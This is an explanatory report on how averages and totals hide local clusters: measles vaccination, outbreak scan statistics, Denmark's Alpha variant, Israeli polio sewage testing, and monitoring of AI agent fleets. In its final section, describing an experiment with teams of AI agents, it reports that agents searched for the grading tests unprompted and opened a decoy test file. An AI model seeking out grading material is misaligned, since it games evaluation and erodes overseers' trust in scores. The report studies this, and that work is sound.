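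This example is less clear-cut than the simulation because R was above 1 even without clustering. The estimate of 1.8 may also be too high, because it ignores people who were immune after catching measles. Clustering seemed to have grown since 1999, when φ was 1.26, but the margins of error overlap. Later events fit the estimates fairly well. From 2012 R* was below 1, and measles fell below one case per 100,000 people and stayed there.

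### How larger reporting areas hide clusters

The correction requires fine-grained data, but American health agencies typically publish vaccination rates by county or state. *Localized Vaccination Surveillance Could Help Prevent Measles Outbreaks*, from the University of Michigan School of Public Health, summarises a simulation of how much these rates hide, which Nina Masters and colleagues published in 2020. Their model city has 256,000 people in a square grid of 256 blocks. Half of all transmission happens within blocks, and the other half happens between adjoining blocks. Exactly 95 percent of the people are vaccinated, and R₀ is 16.

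The researchers arranged the 12,800 unvaccinated people in 336 patterns, from evenly spread to tightly packed. For each pattern they introduced one infected person and calculated the number of cases over a year. Then they replaced each block's vaccination rate with the average for a larger area and ran the model again.

| Size of area for which the model has a vaccination rate | Average predicted cases | Reduction |
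|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people (block) | 3,886 | – |
| 4,000 people | 2,122 | 45% |
| 16,000 people | 911 | 77% |
| 64,000 people (quarter of the city) | 227 | 94% |

(The university's summary gives 99 percent for the last step, but it works out to 94 percent from the study's case counts.) When the researchers spread the unvaccinated people randomly across the city, the model predicted less than one further case.

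For three of the patterns, the model used block-level data to predict that 60, 72 and 74 percent of the susceptible people would catch measles. Averaged over quarters of the city, the three patterns became identical, and the model predicted 51 percent for each.

The choice of statistic mattered as much as the size of the areas. Moran's I, a common measure of clustering that shows whether neighbouring areas resemble each other, explained practically none of the variation in outbreak size. The isolation index explained 80 percent. It is the share of unvaccinated people in the block where the average unvaccinated person lives. If every block is 5 percent unvaccinated, the index is 0.05. If a tenth of the blocks are half unvaccinated and everyone else is vaccinated, the city's average is still 5 percent, but the index is 0.5. The index works better because it estimates how often unvaccinated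 people meet each other, which general measures of clustering don't.

The size of the reductions depends on the patterns that the researchers chose, some of which were extreme. In their model, nobody isolates patients or vaccinates more people once an outbreak begins, so the case numbers are too high to serve as a forecast. But averages also hid risk in Michigan's real records. In the 2018–19 school year, 4.5 percent of the state's kindergartners had a vaccination waiver, which was low enough to meet the 95 percent target. In Oakland County, where a large outbreak occurred that year, the figure was about 7 percent. Rates in the county's school districts ranged from 0 to 23 percent, and in two schools more than half of the kindergartners had waivers. Masters, Delamater and colleagues (2021) analysed Michigan's school records and found that averaging over larger areas led to large errors in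 estimates of how many students were at risk and where they were.

### The outbreaks of 2025 and 2026

Measles has since returned to North America on a much larger scale. The United States confirmed 2,289 cases in 2025 and 6,943 in 2026 by 3 December, the most in any year since 1991, according to official figures in Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026). Twelve people died in 2026. About 97 percent of the patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status. Education Week (2026) points out that the true totals are higher because some people never seek treatment.

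The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026) recorded 6,428 measles cases in Mexico and 5,436 in Canada for 2025. Its August update (PAHO, 2026) added 12,479 in Mexico and 1,114 in Canada for the first 31 weeks of 2026. Canada lost its measles elimination status in November 2025. Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026) reported that the United States and Mexico lost theirs a year later.

Part of this resurgence was visible in the averages. According to the CDC, the American public health agency, vaccination coverage among kindergartners fell from 95.2 percent in 2019–20 to 92.5 percent in 2024–25. CIDRAP's *2026 US measles total nears 1,000* (2026) reported that early in 2026 only ten states and Washington, DC, were still at 95 percent or more. The national figure showed that the country was becoming more vulnerable, but not where outbreaks would start.

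*The hidden map of measles risk* (2026) describes a search for those places using vaccination records from more than 50,000 schools in 45 states and Washington, DC. It illustrates the problem with a school of 40 pupils, 28 of them unvaccinated. If the four other schools in the district have a total of 870 pupils and a vaccination rate of 98 percent, the district's average is 95 percent. The researchers estimated R for schools, districts and counties, using a model in which children mix most with their classmates and less with children further away. The average R for schools passed 1 in 2022–23 and has since risen to about 1.2, while the county estimates stayed below 1 throughout.

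Gaines County in Texas had an R below 1 when a large outbreak began there in January 2025. In Loop, one of its school districts, only 20 percent of pupils had received the vaccine. South Carolina's outbreak of nearly a thousand cases began in Spartanburg County, where one school had 21 percent coverage.

The researchers checked whether their estimates would have identified where seven outbreaks between 2017 and 2026 started. School-level estimates placed all seven starting points in the top tenth for risk, district-level estimates six, and county-level estimates three. The finer-grained estimates clearly did better, but seven outbreaks is a small sample, and the test doesn't count false alarms. The top tenth of 50,000 schools is 5,000 schools, most of which will probably never start a large outbreak. A county also contains more schools than districts, so it is more likely to include a school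 with a very high estimate than a district with one.

A county health department with accurate figures for every school in its area could still underestimate the risk, because some school districts lie in more than one county and children mix across the boundaries. When the researchers included these shared districts in their model, 21 of Minnesota's 87 counties and 26 of Texas's 254 rose above the threshold only because of their neighbours.

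California shows that a high average does provide some protection. It reported kindergarten coverage above 95 percent for 2024–25. It still had 53 measles cases in 2026 by late July, more than twice its total for 2025, but that is a small number for a state of nearly 40 million people.

### When the average matters more than the clusters

Clustering has the largest relative effect on outbreak risk when immunity is near the target. Truelove and colleagues found that an outbreak was more than 20 times as likely under high clustering as under none when 95 percent of people were immune, but 1.9 times as likely at 90 percent and 1.4 times as likely at 85 percent.

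The reason is that outbreaks are already likely when coverage is low. At 85 percent coverage, R is 2.25 without clustering. In a simple model of chance, one case starts an outbreak with probability 1 − 1/R, or 56 percent. High clustering raises R to about 3.7 but the probability only to 73 percent. At 95 percent coverage, clustering raises R from below 1 to above it, making an outbreak quite likely instead of practically impossible.

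Truelove and colleagues therefore recommend that countries with average coverage of 90 percent or less concentrate on raising it, and that countries above 90 percent set local targets. The United States, at 92.5 percent, has reason to do both, because its R would be slightly above 1 even if its unvaccinated children were evenly spread and the vaccine never failed.

*Discovery of under immunized spatial clusters using network scan statistics* (Cadena, Falcone and colleagues, 2019) searched Minnesota for groups of adjoining areas with unusually many unvaccinated children. The statewide vaccination rate was 96.2 percent, but the search found a cluster in Minneapolis and St. Paul at 81.2 percent, with 668 unvaccinated children where an even spread would have produced 137. Some clusters are also much more dangerous than others, and this kind of search finds gaps in coverage without showing what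 would happen if measles reached them.

Moon, Marathe and Vullikanti (2023), in *Are all underimmunized measles clusters equally critical?*, added that step for Virginia. They built a simulated contact network of 7.7 million people and found three clusters with coverage between 88 and 91 percent, although the state as a whole was around the 95 percent target. They introduced one case into each cluster 300 times and counted how often more than 500 people became infected. Only one cluster posed a serious risk. But when they lowered coverage among children by 5 percent, which lowered the rate for the whole population by only 0.8 percent, one of the other two clusters became highly dangerous. A list of clusters and their vaccination rates would not have predicted this.

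The risk also depends on how people respond to an outbreak. *The role of vaccination coverage, individual behaviors, and the public health response* simulated measles in California with health workers who trace patients' contacts. Coverage of 80 percent was enough to prevent outbreaks at the lowest level of clustering, and about 95 percent was enough at every level. But Masters and colleagues found that large outbreaks were possible even at 99 percent. Their model has no public health response, which probably explains much of the difference.

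### From children to agents

As with measles, the risk to a fleet of agents depends on who contacts whom. Suppose that 10 of the example company's 200 agents accept any figure they receive without checking it, and that every agent sends results to 15 others each day. A dashboard would show that 95 percent of agents check their inputs. If the ten agents that don't check are scattered at random, each has on average about 0.7 partners that also don't check, and a wrong price will usually stop spreading after a step or two. If the ten mostly work with each other, and each has five such partners, the wrong price will probably reach all of them. In both cases the dashboard shows 95 percent, and it shows no wrong answers until a wrong price arrives.

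The measles numbers don't apply to agents. Nobody has measured an R₀ for agents, the number of others that one mistaken agent would mislead if none of them checked their inputs. Without it, an operator can't use the formula 1 − 1/R₀ to calculate what share of agents should check their inputs, and there is no reason to expect 95 percent. There may not be a single R₀ either, since an agent that rejects a wrong price might accept a wrong instruction. A model update could also change within a day how carefully every agent checks its inputs, whereas a child's immunity usually lasts for years.

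Agents also have no equivalent of the contact curve. Distance from home predicts fairly well whom a child will meet, but any agent in the example fleet can message any other. This matters less than the missing R₀, because good traces record the contacts themselves. An operator who knew which agents were careless could calculate φ directly by dividing the careless share of those agents' partners by the careless share of the whole fleet. Finding out which agents are careless is harder, because traces can't show how an agent would handle a wrong figure if it has never received one.

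Even a correct R* would cover only mistakes that pass from one agent to another. Agents that share a model can also fail together, and separating them into small groups would not prevent that.

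## Case totals that hid local outbreaks and a new virus variant

Vaccination rates describe how vulnerable a population is before a disease arrives. Once it is spreading, health agencies rely mainly on case counts, which can also hide important changes. An outbreak in a few neighbourhoods may barely change a citywide total, and a national total can fall while a more contagious variant spreads. If a virus infects people without making them ill, agencies have no cases to count.

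### Searching a map for clusters

Suppose an average of two people a day go to hospital with diarrhoea from each of a city's 200 postal areas. An outbreak then doubles the number from ten of these areas, which raises the citywide total from 400 a day to 420. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, that is a rise of one standard deviation, and a Shewhart chart would take about 44 days to signal. The total for the ten areas rises from 20 to 40, a rise of 4.5 standard deviations. A chart of those areas alone would probably signal on the first day, but nobody knows in advance which ten areas to chart.

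A spatial scan statistic tests a huge number of possible groups of neighbouring areas and then allows for having tested so many. Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, describe a version that they developed for New York City. Every day, 38 hospital emergency departments sent the city's health department a record of each patient's complaint and home ZIP code (an American postal area). The method has six steps:

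1. Draw a circle on the map and combine it with a period of days that ends today. The result is a "cylinder", with the circle as its base and the number of days as its height. New York used 446 centre points, radii of up to 5 kilometres and periods of one to seven days.
2. Calculate the expected number of cases in each cylinder from the last 30 days of data. An area that had 2 percent of all cases over the 30 days should have 2 percent of each day's cases.
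3. Give each cylinder a score for how strongly its cases exceed the expected number.
4. Keep the highest score.
5. Shuffle the dates among the cases, leave the locations as they are, and find the highest score again. Repeat this 999 times.
6. Rank the real highest score among the 1,000 results. If it comes first, chance would produce such a result only about once in 1,000 days.

For a cylinder with c observed and μ expected cases, out of C cases in the whole dataset, the score is a likelihood ratio:

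ln(score) = c × ln(c/μ) + (C − c) × ln((C − c)/(C − μ))

The first term measures the excess inside the cylinder, and the second the matching shortfall elsewhere.

Kulldorff and colleagues tested the method on a year of past records of diarrhoea. The strongest signal by home address came on 9 February 2002, from 17 ZIP codes in the southern Bronx and northern Manhattan that had 63 cases in two days, when 34.7 were expected. By the formula, these numbers were about 10,000 times as probable with an outbreak there as without one, but the search covers so many cylinders that chance alone would produce a score this high about every five and a half years. On 10 February, diarrhoea visits across the city began a sharp rise that lasted until 20 March, and laboratory tests pointed to rotavirus. Signals from three hospitals on 1 and 2 November also came just before a citywide outbreak, probably of norovirus.

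Kulldorff and colleagues counted at most two false alarms at a threshold that should have given one a year. To get this count, they assumed afterwards that every cluster close in time to a citywide outbreak was part of it. The strongest hospital signal was ten patients in Queens, where 2.3 were expected, and it matched no known outbreak.

The scan can miss a rise that a simple total would show. It calculates the expected numbers from each day's total, so if cases double everywhere at once, the expected numbers double too. *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection* (Neill, 2009) compared 12 versions of the scan by adding artificial outbreaks to real health data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Kulldorff's original statistic, which also compares each area with the rest of the map, was very poor at detecting widespread outbreaks. A version that compared each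 area only with its own history detected these much better, but Kulldorff's was better for small outbreaks where daily counts were high. A cluster that has lasted the whole 30-day window also looks normal, as it would with any moving baseline.

When New York first ran the method, it gave several highly significant false alarms because hospitals had failed to send some of their data. If one hospital's records are missing, the others have a larger share of the day's cases, which can look like a cluster. False alarms from chance also add up across searches, as they do across control charts. The department ran six searches a day, one by home address and one by hospital for each of three kinds of complaint.

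### How fine the map has to be

The scan requires data on where patients live, and health agencies often replace exact addresses with larger areas to protect privacy. Ozonoff, Jeffery and colleagues (2007), in *Effect of spatial resolution on cluster detection*, used a simulation to measure how much this impairs detection. In each of 3,000 datasets, they scattered 90 cases evenly over a circular region and put ten more into a small square, between 2.5 and 10 percent as wide as the region. They then moved every case to a reference point in its grid square, using 12 grids of different coarseness. A detection counted only if the scan placed the cluster close to its true centre.

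The scan detected nearly all the clusters when it used exact locations and about 40 percent when it used the coarsest grid. It reported a cluster in the wrong place in 2 percent of datasets with exact locations and in nearly 20 percent with the finest grid, and this share rose only slowly as the grid became coarser. On a map of Boston, the finest grid would correspond roughly to census tracts and the second coarsest to ZIP codes.

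*Influence of Spatial Resolution on Space-Time Disease Cluster Detection* (Jones and Kulldorff, 2012) found a much smaller loss. Jones and Kulldorff started from 122,500 insurance records of viral lung infections in and around Tennessee and built 10,000 datasets of 1,000 cases, each with an artificial three-month outbreak. The outbreaks varied in size and raised the risk of infection by up to ten times. They then ran the scan on each dataset by address, by ZIP code and by county.

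| Average change compared with exact addresses | ZIP codes | Counties |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding any significant cluster | −1.4% | −2.0% |
| Chance of finding one close to the true centre | −1.8% | −7.1% |
| Share of the outbreak's cases inside the reported area | +18.8% | +19.1% |
| Share of cases in the reported area that belong to the outbreak | −25.8% | −37.3% |

The results in the last two rows have the same cause. When all of a county's cases are placed at one point, the circle has to reach from one county's point to another's to include them, so it takes in more of the outbreak but also many unrelated cases. A health department with county data would usually still learn that something was wrong, but its inspectors would spend more of their time in the wrong places.

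The two studies' different definitions of detection explain only part of their disagreement, because the second row of the table uses the same definition as Ozonoff and colleagues. Jones and Kulldorff point to other differences in design, including the fixed size and very high risk of the earlier study's clusters. The size of the outbreak relative to the reporting area probably matters most. In the 2007 simulation, the coarsest grid squares were at least two and a half times as wide as any cluster. In Tennessee, the artificial outbreaks were squares up to 96 kilometres wide, and if their sizes were evenly spread, about three quarters were larger than an average county. Jeffery, Ozonoff and Pagano (2014) support this explanation in *The effect of spatial aggregation on performance*, which used a different mapping method and found that aggregation reduced performance less when the high-risk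 area extended over several reporting units.

Exact addresses weren't enough for the scan to reliably find the smallest outbreaks in Tennessee either. When an outbreak had a radius of up to 16 kilometres, the scan found a significant cluster at most 26 percent of the time, even if the risk inside was ten times normal. Few people lived in such small areas, so the outbreaks contained few cases.

Real influenza records show that combining data by state can delay detection of a flu season and obscure where it began. Lee, Arab and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial aggregation choice in the era of digital and administrative surveillance data*, used American insurance claims to date the start of seven flu seasons from 2002 to 2009. By the time a state's combined data showed that the season had begun, an average of 62 percent of its population lived in counties where it had already started. For the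 peak of the season, the figure was 70 percent. Analyses by state and by county also disagreed about where seasons began. The most probable source counties were at least partly inside the most probable source states in only three of the seven seasons.

These results are less certain than those of the simulations because nobody knows the true start of a flu season. Some of the early county dates could be chance fluctuations in small numbers. A combined series would also normally cross its threshold around the time that areas with half the population had crossed theirs, so 62 percent is a modest delay. Lee and colleagues found that state and county data differed more at the start of the season than at the peak, when flu was more evenly spread, so aggregation was most misleading when a warning would have been most useful.

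Dividing a fleet into smaller groups also leaves fewer errors to count in each group. With an error rate of 3 percent on 1,000 requests a day, the example company has about 30 errors a day, or 0.15 per agent. If one agent's error rate tripled, it would make only about one error every two days. A group of 25 agents has enough errors to chart, but a problem with three of them could be lost in the group's total. Scanning many possible groups could help. The search of Enron's e-mails used the same idea, but defined each group by a person's contacts instead of a circle.

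Privacy depends partly on who sees the data. Ozonoff and colleagues argue that agencies should find trustworthy people to handle exact locations, just as patients trust doctors with their records. The company can protect privacy more easily in its interaction network by keeping the sender, receiver and time of each message and deleting the customer's text. However, it would need the text to find out what kind of error an agent had made.

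### Denmark's falling total

Dividing cases by place would not have been enough in the winter of 2020–21, when a new variant of the Covid virus was spreading through Europe. British scientists had identified the variant, Alpha or B.1.1.7, in samples from September 2020. Denmark's first known case of it dates from 14 November. In December the country went into partial lockdown, and its total case numbers began to fall.

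Danish laboratories also sequenced the genetic code of many positive samples, which showed what share were Alpha. The figures below come from Denmark's public health institute, Statens Serum Institut (2021). The last two columns are estimates, made by multiplying each week's cases by the relevant share of sequenced samples.

| Week starting | Confirmed cases | Alpha share | Alpha cases | Other cases |
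|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December | 14,535 | 2.0% | 300 | 14,240 |
| 4 January | 11,289 | 3.7% | 420 | 10,870 |
| 11 January | 6,988 | 7.1% | 500 | 6,490 |
| 18 January | 5,315 | 12.8% | 680 | 4,630 |
| 25 January | 3,611 | 19.5% | 700 | 2,910 |
| 1 February | 3,084 | 29.6% | 910 | 2,170 |
| 8 February | 2,707 | 47.4% | 1,280 | 1,420 |
| 15 February | 3,325 | 65.8% | 2,190 | 1,140 |

From the first week to the seventh, the total fell by 81 percent while Alpha cases roughly quadrupled. Kupferschmidt (2021) described this as two epidemics, one shrinking fast and a smaller one growing slowly. The pattern resembles the offsetting changes in the mix of hard and easy requests, except that Alpha cases would eventually dominate the total.

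### Adding a shrinking and a growing epidemic

Michaelsen, Bennedbæk and colleagues (2022), in *Introduction and transmission of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7*, estimated both growth rates for the five weeks from 4 January, when restrictions didn't change. Alpha grew by 0.021 a day and the other lineages by −0.062, or about 2 percent up and 6 percent down. If A and B are the numbers of Alpha and other cases at the start, the total after t days is

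Total = A × exp(0.021t) + B × exp(−0.062t)

Starting from 420 and 10,870 cases a week, the formula gives about 5,100 cases after two weeks and 2,700 after four. The actual totals were 5,315 and 3,084.

The growth rate of the total is the average of the two rates, weighted by each part's share of cases. If s is Alpha's share,

Growth rate of the total = 0.021s − 0.062(1 − s)

In the week of 4 January, when Alpha's share s was 3.7 percent, the total's growth rate was −0.059, almost the same as for the older lineages alone. Whatever the starting numbers, the total stops falling only when s reaches 0.062/(0.062 + 0.021), or 75 percent. With these growth rates, Alpha would therefore cause most of the country's infections well before the total began to rise.

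The actual total rose in the week of 15 February, when Alpha's share was 66 percent. Alpha had grown faster than the formula assumes, probably because primary schools partly reopened on 8 February and two regions had large superspreading events.

Michaelsen and colleagues assumed 5.5 days between one infection and the next, so the growth rates correspond to a reproduction number of about 0.71 for the older lineages and 1.12 for Alpha. The restrictions that were reducing infections with the older lineages were therefore too weak to stop Alpha from spreading.

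An analyst could have found a sign of Alpha's growth in the total case count. A single shrinking epidemic loses about the same percentage each week, whereas the sum of a shrinking and a growing one falls more and more slowly. Denmark's weekly declines from 4 January were 38, 24, 32, 15 and 12 percent. But the slowdown became clear only in February, when Alpha already made up about 30 percent of cases. Other changes, such as more testing or less caution, could also have caused the slowdown.

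The sequenced samples gave a much earlier warning. Statens Serum Institut's *Udvikling i smitte med engelsk virusvariant* (2021), dated 1 January, reported 3, 10, 19 and 36 Alpha samples in four successive weeks, out of 1,582 to 2,195 sequenced each week. Alpha's share had roughly doubled every week. On 2 January, when Alpha was still under 2 percent of cases, Danish modellers predicted that it would pass 50 percent in the middle of February, and it did. According to Michaelsen and colleagues, this forecast was a key argument for extending the lockdown.

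Press Herald reported that Tyra Grove Krause of the institute compared the falling case numbers to water retreating from a beach before a tsunami. The large surge in infections didn't come, and Denmark kept the epidemic under control while it gradually reopened. The government had acted on the warning, so the lack of a surge doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

A variant's share of cases can grow even if it isn't more contagious, because travellers might keep bringing it in or it might happen to reach a few crowded events. In *Increased transmissibility of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7*, Lyngse, Mølbak and colleagues (2021) compared how the virus spread within 5,241 Danish households, which doesn't depend on how many cases came from abroad. When the first infected person had Alpha, 38 percent of the others in the household caught the virus, compared with 27 percent for other lineages.

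The mix of variants can also change greatly without making the total misleading. During England's lockdown in early 2021, new Alpha cases fell from about 50,000 a day to about 2,750 on 1 April, according to *Genomic reconstruction of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*. The lineage that had been most common in November fell to fewer than ten cases a day. Alpha had almost completely replaced it, but both were shrinking, so the falling total correctly showed the direction of the epidemic.

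### Sequencing and the missing S gene

Sequencing reads nearly the whole genetic code of a virus, so it can reveal a variant that nobody was looking for. But someone has to recognise that the variant matters. Danish laboratories had uploaded Alpha sequences to an international database before anyone in Denmark knew their importance. British scientists noticed the match, and a European warning system alerted Denmark on 14 December, a month after the country's first Alpha case.

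Sequencing was also slow. In the early weeks, results took a median of 11 days, and Danish laboratories sequenced at most about a quarter of positive samples. The data were good enough for a forecast but came too late to trace contacts before they infected others. Denmark later sequenced more than 90 percent of positive samples, and the median wait fell to four days.

Some English laboratories discovered a faster method by luck. The standard Covid test they were already running, called TaqPath, checks for three pieces of the virus's genetic code, one of them in the S gene. Alpha lacks a few letters at the place the test checks in this gene, so an Alpha sample tests positive for the other two pieces but not for the S gene. This result is called S-gene target failure. Nyberg, Twohig and colleagues (2021) used it as a stand-in for sequencing in *Risk of hospital admission for patients with SARS-CoV-2*,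 a study of 839,278 patients. *Biological Properties of SARS-CoV-2 Variants* reports that the share of positive tests with this pattern at one hospital in Lebanon rose from 16 to 60 percent in 12 days.

S-gene target failure can mislead, because other lineages can have the same deletion and a new variant may not. Laboratories need to sequence some samples to know which variant the pattern indicates in a given place and month. Denmark planned to use sequencing to discover variants and a quick test for one of Alpha's mutations to track Alpha in all positive samples.

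An operator could treat an agent fleet's failures in the same way. Suppose the example company's total failures are falling because it is fixing an old software fault, while a new kind of failure spreads from agent to agent. An automatic classifier could track the types of failure that engineers have already defined, but it might label the new kind "other". Someone would have to read a random sample of failed tasks to discover it.

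The company would have far less data than Denmark had. Denmark estimated the 2.0 percent share from 3,908 sequenced samples, with a range of 1.6 to 2.5 percent. If the company read all of its roughly 210 failures in a week, a new type with a 2 percent share would appear about four times. Four cases are enough to notice a new type, but they are consistent with any share from about 0.5 to 5 percent, so the company would need several more weeks to tell whether that share was growing.

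### Poliovirus without paralysis

Breaking down case counts by district or virus type can reveal an outbreak only if cases have been recorded. In 2013, a wild poliovirus spread through Israel without causing any known case of paralysis, so the count would have been zero for every district and every type.

Countries normally watch for polio by investigating sudden paralysis. Most infections don't cause paralysis, so this method detects only a small fraction of them. That fraction is usually assumed to be about one in 200, according to *Environmental Surveillance for Poliovirus and Other Enteroviruses*, but for Israel in 2013 researchers assumed one in 7,000. The chance that 1,000 infections would produce no detected case is less than 1 percent at one in 200 and 87 percent at one in 7,000.

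The difference came from the vaccine. *Lessons learned from the 2009–2010 H1N1 outbreak* explains that Israel switched from a live oral vaccine to an inactivated one in 2004. The inactivated vaccine protects people from paralysis but gives them less immunity in the gut, so vaccinated children can still carry the virus and pass it on. In the southern region where the virus first appeared, 90 to 95 percent of people had been immunised. This high vaccination rate kept children healthy, so doctors did not see the paralysis cases they relied on to detect the virus.

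Israel found the virus because it also tested sewage. Infected people shed poliovirus in their stool whether or not they are ill. In April 2013, routine samples from Beer Sheva and Rahat contained wild poliovirus, and by 1 September laboratories had found it in 87 of 220 samples nationwide. *Vaccination uptake and income inequalities within a mass vaccination campaign* describes how the authorities extended sampling to sites serving up to 80 percent of the population, tested weekly instead of monthly, and gave children the oral vaccine as well. By August 2014, all the sites were testing negative. Genetic analysis traced the virus to Pakistan and linked it closely to sewage samples taken in Cairo in December 2012, according to *Surveillance Systems to Track Progress Toward Global Polio Eradication*.

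A sewage sample is itself an aggregate, since it mixes waste from thousands of people and doesn't show who is infected. It worked better than individual medical records because it measured infection directly, while even more detailed records could have shown only paralysis.

*Polio eradication* mentions substantial practical and financial obstacles to using sewage testing widely in densely populated countries. *Emergence of genetically linked vaccine-originated poliovirus type 2* described Israel's routine network in 2022 as sampling 15 sites once a month and covering about half the population. Most samples contain harmless virus from the oral vaccine, so a positive result means little until a laboratory identifies the type. In 2022, sequencing showed that type 2 viruses from three separate parts of the Jerusalem region were related and accumulating mutations, although Israel was not using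 a type 2 oral vaccine at the time.

A fleet could have the same problem if its final check is very good. Suppose the example company's support agents look up every price again before they answer a customer. A wrong price could then spread among the other agents without appearing in any answer, and the error rate would stay at zero however finely the company broke it down. To find the mistake, the company would have to sample the messages and files that agents exchange, even when no task had failed. Agents often correct their own drafts, so many of the errors in the sample would be harmless, and someone would have to separate those from the errors that other agents were copying.

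## Experiments on how AI agent teams organise themselves

So far, most of the evidence that a steady score can hide a changed structure has come from people, viruses and simulated networks. To test whether this also holds for AI agents, researchers have to run teams of them, grade the results and record how they worked together. In the most detailed experiment of this kind, teams with nearly the same pass rate had organised themselves very differently.

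In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded 1,902 runs in which AI agents wrote a small program. A run succeeded only if the program passed every test in a fixed set. All the agents used the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a change of model can't explain the differences between runs.

Destefanis and Aste used two kinds of task. In the distributed task, they split a program's specification into four parts and gave them to the agents without telling them who held which part. In the chained task, each agent handled one or more consecutive steps of a calculation and was told only which step came just before its own. The teams usually had between one and eight agents, and in some teams one agent's prompt named it the coordinator. Some teams had to exchange everything through shared files, some could choose whether to use files, and some could not use them.

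### Why the network has to include files

In this experiment, the interaction network includes files as well as agents. A message is a link from one agent to another, a write is a link from an agent to a file, and a read is a link from a file to an agent. Every link has a time and a size.

A network that includes only messages would miss much of the coordination between agents. Suppose one agent writes the specification into a file and six others read it at different times. All seven now have the same information, although none has sent a message. A file also outlasts the agent that wrote it, so it can carry information between agents that never run at the same time. If the network includes the file, an engineer can see which agent wrote it and whether each reader opened it before or after a correction.

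The record is still incomplete because agents can also read and write files through shell commands, which leave no link. In ten of the runs, even the write that created the finished program is missing.

### Similar pass rates, different networks

The clearest comparison comes from 184 runs in which eight agents worked on a distributed task and two of them held contradictory rules. These runs belong to an extra batch with the grading tests moved out of reach, because agents in the main runs had looked for the tests unprompted. In four fifths of the extra runs, agents still opened a decoy test file, which the grades could not show. This table combines the teams with and without a coordinator.

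| Shared files | Runs that passed every test | One-to-one messages per run |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | 41 of 62 (66%) | 108 |
| Allowed | 49 of 62 (79%) | 134 |
| Required | 48 of 60 (80%) | 26 |

Teams that had to use files passed about as often as teams that could choose, but they sent only a fifth as many one-to-one messages. A chart of the pass rate would probably show no difference between them. (With about 60 runs in each row, the true pass rates could still differ by up to 15 percentage points.)

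A chart of cost would show a difference, but the direction depends on the task. In the main runs with eight agents, requiring files cut the amount of text the models wrote by about 42 percent on the distributed task and raised it by about 10 percent on the chained one. An alert that triggers only when cost is too high would miss the drop on the distributed task.

The total number of messages can stay nearly the same while their pattern changes. On a longer chained task with 16 steps, teams of eight agents sent an average of 47.0 messages per run and teams of 16 sent 46.8. But messages to a single named agent fell from 34.6 to 12.2, and broadcasts to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0. An operator would expect some change after doubling a team, but here real agents produced the kind of cancellation that earlier sections described with invented figures. All 20 of the 16-agent runs passed,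 as did ten more in which the agents had to use files, although those ten used an average of 578,000 tokens, compared with 333,000 for the first 20.

In an exploratory analysis, Destefanis and Aste also found that measures of network structure explained only about a tenth of the variation in runs' outcomes. Failed runs tended to have more messages, but this may be because a team in trouble has more to discuss.

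### What shapes the network

The task had a large effect on who talked to whom. Destefanis and Aste counted two agents as partners if either had sent the other at least two messages. In teams of eight, agents on the distributed task averaged 5.5 partners out of a possible seven, and most of those partners were also partners of each other. Agents on the chained task averaged 3.0. On the 16-step chain, with one step per agent, the average was 0.28 out of a possible 15, because most of the remaining messages were broadcasts and the agents passed their work along in files.

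*Silo-Bench* (2026) tests teams of agents whose members each hold part of the information. The agents formed communication patterns that roughly suited the task without being told to, but they also sent unnecessary messages. The density of communication fell as teams grew.

This complicates monitoring. If the example company's customers began to send more requests that divide naturally into a chain of steps, its agents might exchange fewer messages even though the agents hadn't changed. An engineer would need to compare block rates within one type of task to tell a change in the agents from a change in the work.

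Naming a coordinator, by contrast, had almost no effect. Destefanis and Aste looked for channels that carried an unusually large share of an agent's messages, a sign of a hub. In teams of eight, they found none among 1,170 channels on the distributed task and two among 1,077 on the chained task. Coordinators didn't reliably improve the pass rate either. The only instruction was a sentence in one agent's prompt, so software that forces all messages through a coordinator might have a different effect. But an operator can't assume that agents follow the roles in their prompts.

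Message counts for individual agents can also be misleading. In a team of eight agents, four each held one part of a specification and four held none. Those without a part sent an average of 13.7 messages each, compared with 8.4 for those with one. The agents with the least to contribute looked the busiest, probably because they had to ask the others for everything.

### A rounding rule that no agent owned

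One failure in the experiment came directly from how the work was divided. The task was a chain of eight steps that calculated invoices. Teams of two and four agents passed nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten.

The teams of eight failed each time at the boundary between the seventh step, which calculated tax, and the eighth, which formatted the invoice. The agents had to round either at each step or only once at the end. The choice can change the result, since three amounts of $0.334 add up to $0.99 if an agent rounds each one first and to $1.00 if it rounds only the total. The specification settled the question, but the answer was split between two agents' instructions. One had to pass on the tax unrounded, and the other had to do all the rounding. In smaller teams, one agent handled both steps and could put the two instructions together, but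 in teams of eight no agent was responsible for the boundary.

More communication didn't solve the problem. The agents discussed rounding in all ten failed runs, and they exchanged more messages than the teams of four did. Destefanis and Aste had to read the transcripts and the specification to find the cause, because the network only showed that the failing boundary lay between two agents.

The pass rate did reveal this failure, because the tests compared every figure with a known answer. A technical success rate would have counted all eight steps as successes.

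### How much identical teams vary

Destefanis and Aste also measured how much structure varies when nothing has changed. They ran 27 configurations of each task twice, with identical prompts and ten runs each time.

On the chained task, the average number of messages typically differed by only about 7 percent between the two collections. After a correction for multiple comparisons, no configuration differed significantly on that task, but 13 of the 27 did on the distributed task. In the most extreme case, teams sent an average of 31.4 messages per run in one collection and 2.0 in the other.

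On the distributed task, the two collections gave different estimates of how messaging grows with team size. If the number of messages is proportional to nᵇ, where n is the number of agents, then doubling the team doubles the messages when b is 1 and quadruples them when b is 2. The estimate of b was 1.76 in one collection and 2.44 in the other, and the margins of error did not overlap. Going from two agents to eight would multiply the number of messages by about 11 at the lower value and 29 at the higher one. On the chained task, the two estimates were nearly identical, at 1.92 and 1.93.

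Pass rates barely reflected these differences. Teams of eight agents that had contradictory rules and were allowed to use files passed eight of ten runs in one collection and all ten in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they used an average of 18.0 different files per run in one collection and 4.3 in the other. Some of the extra files may have been grading material, which agents opened most often in these configurations.

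The reason for the variation is unclear. Gradual drift can't explain it, because the two collections overlapped in time. Destefanis and Aste point out that the variation was largest where the task left agents the most freedom to organise themselves. The supplier may also have changed something on its computers while keeping the same model name, though such a change should probably have affected the chained task as well.

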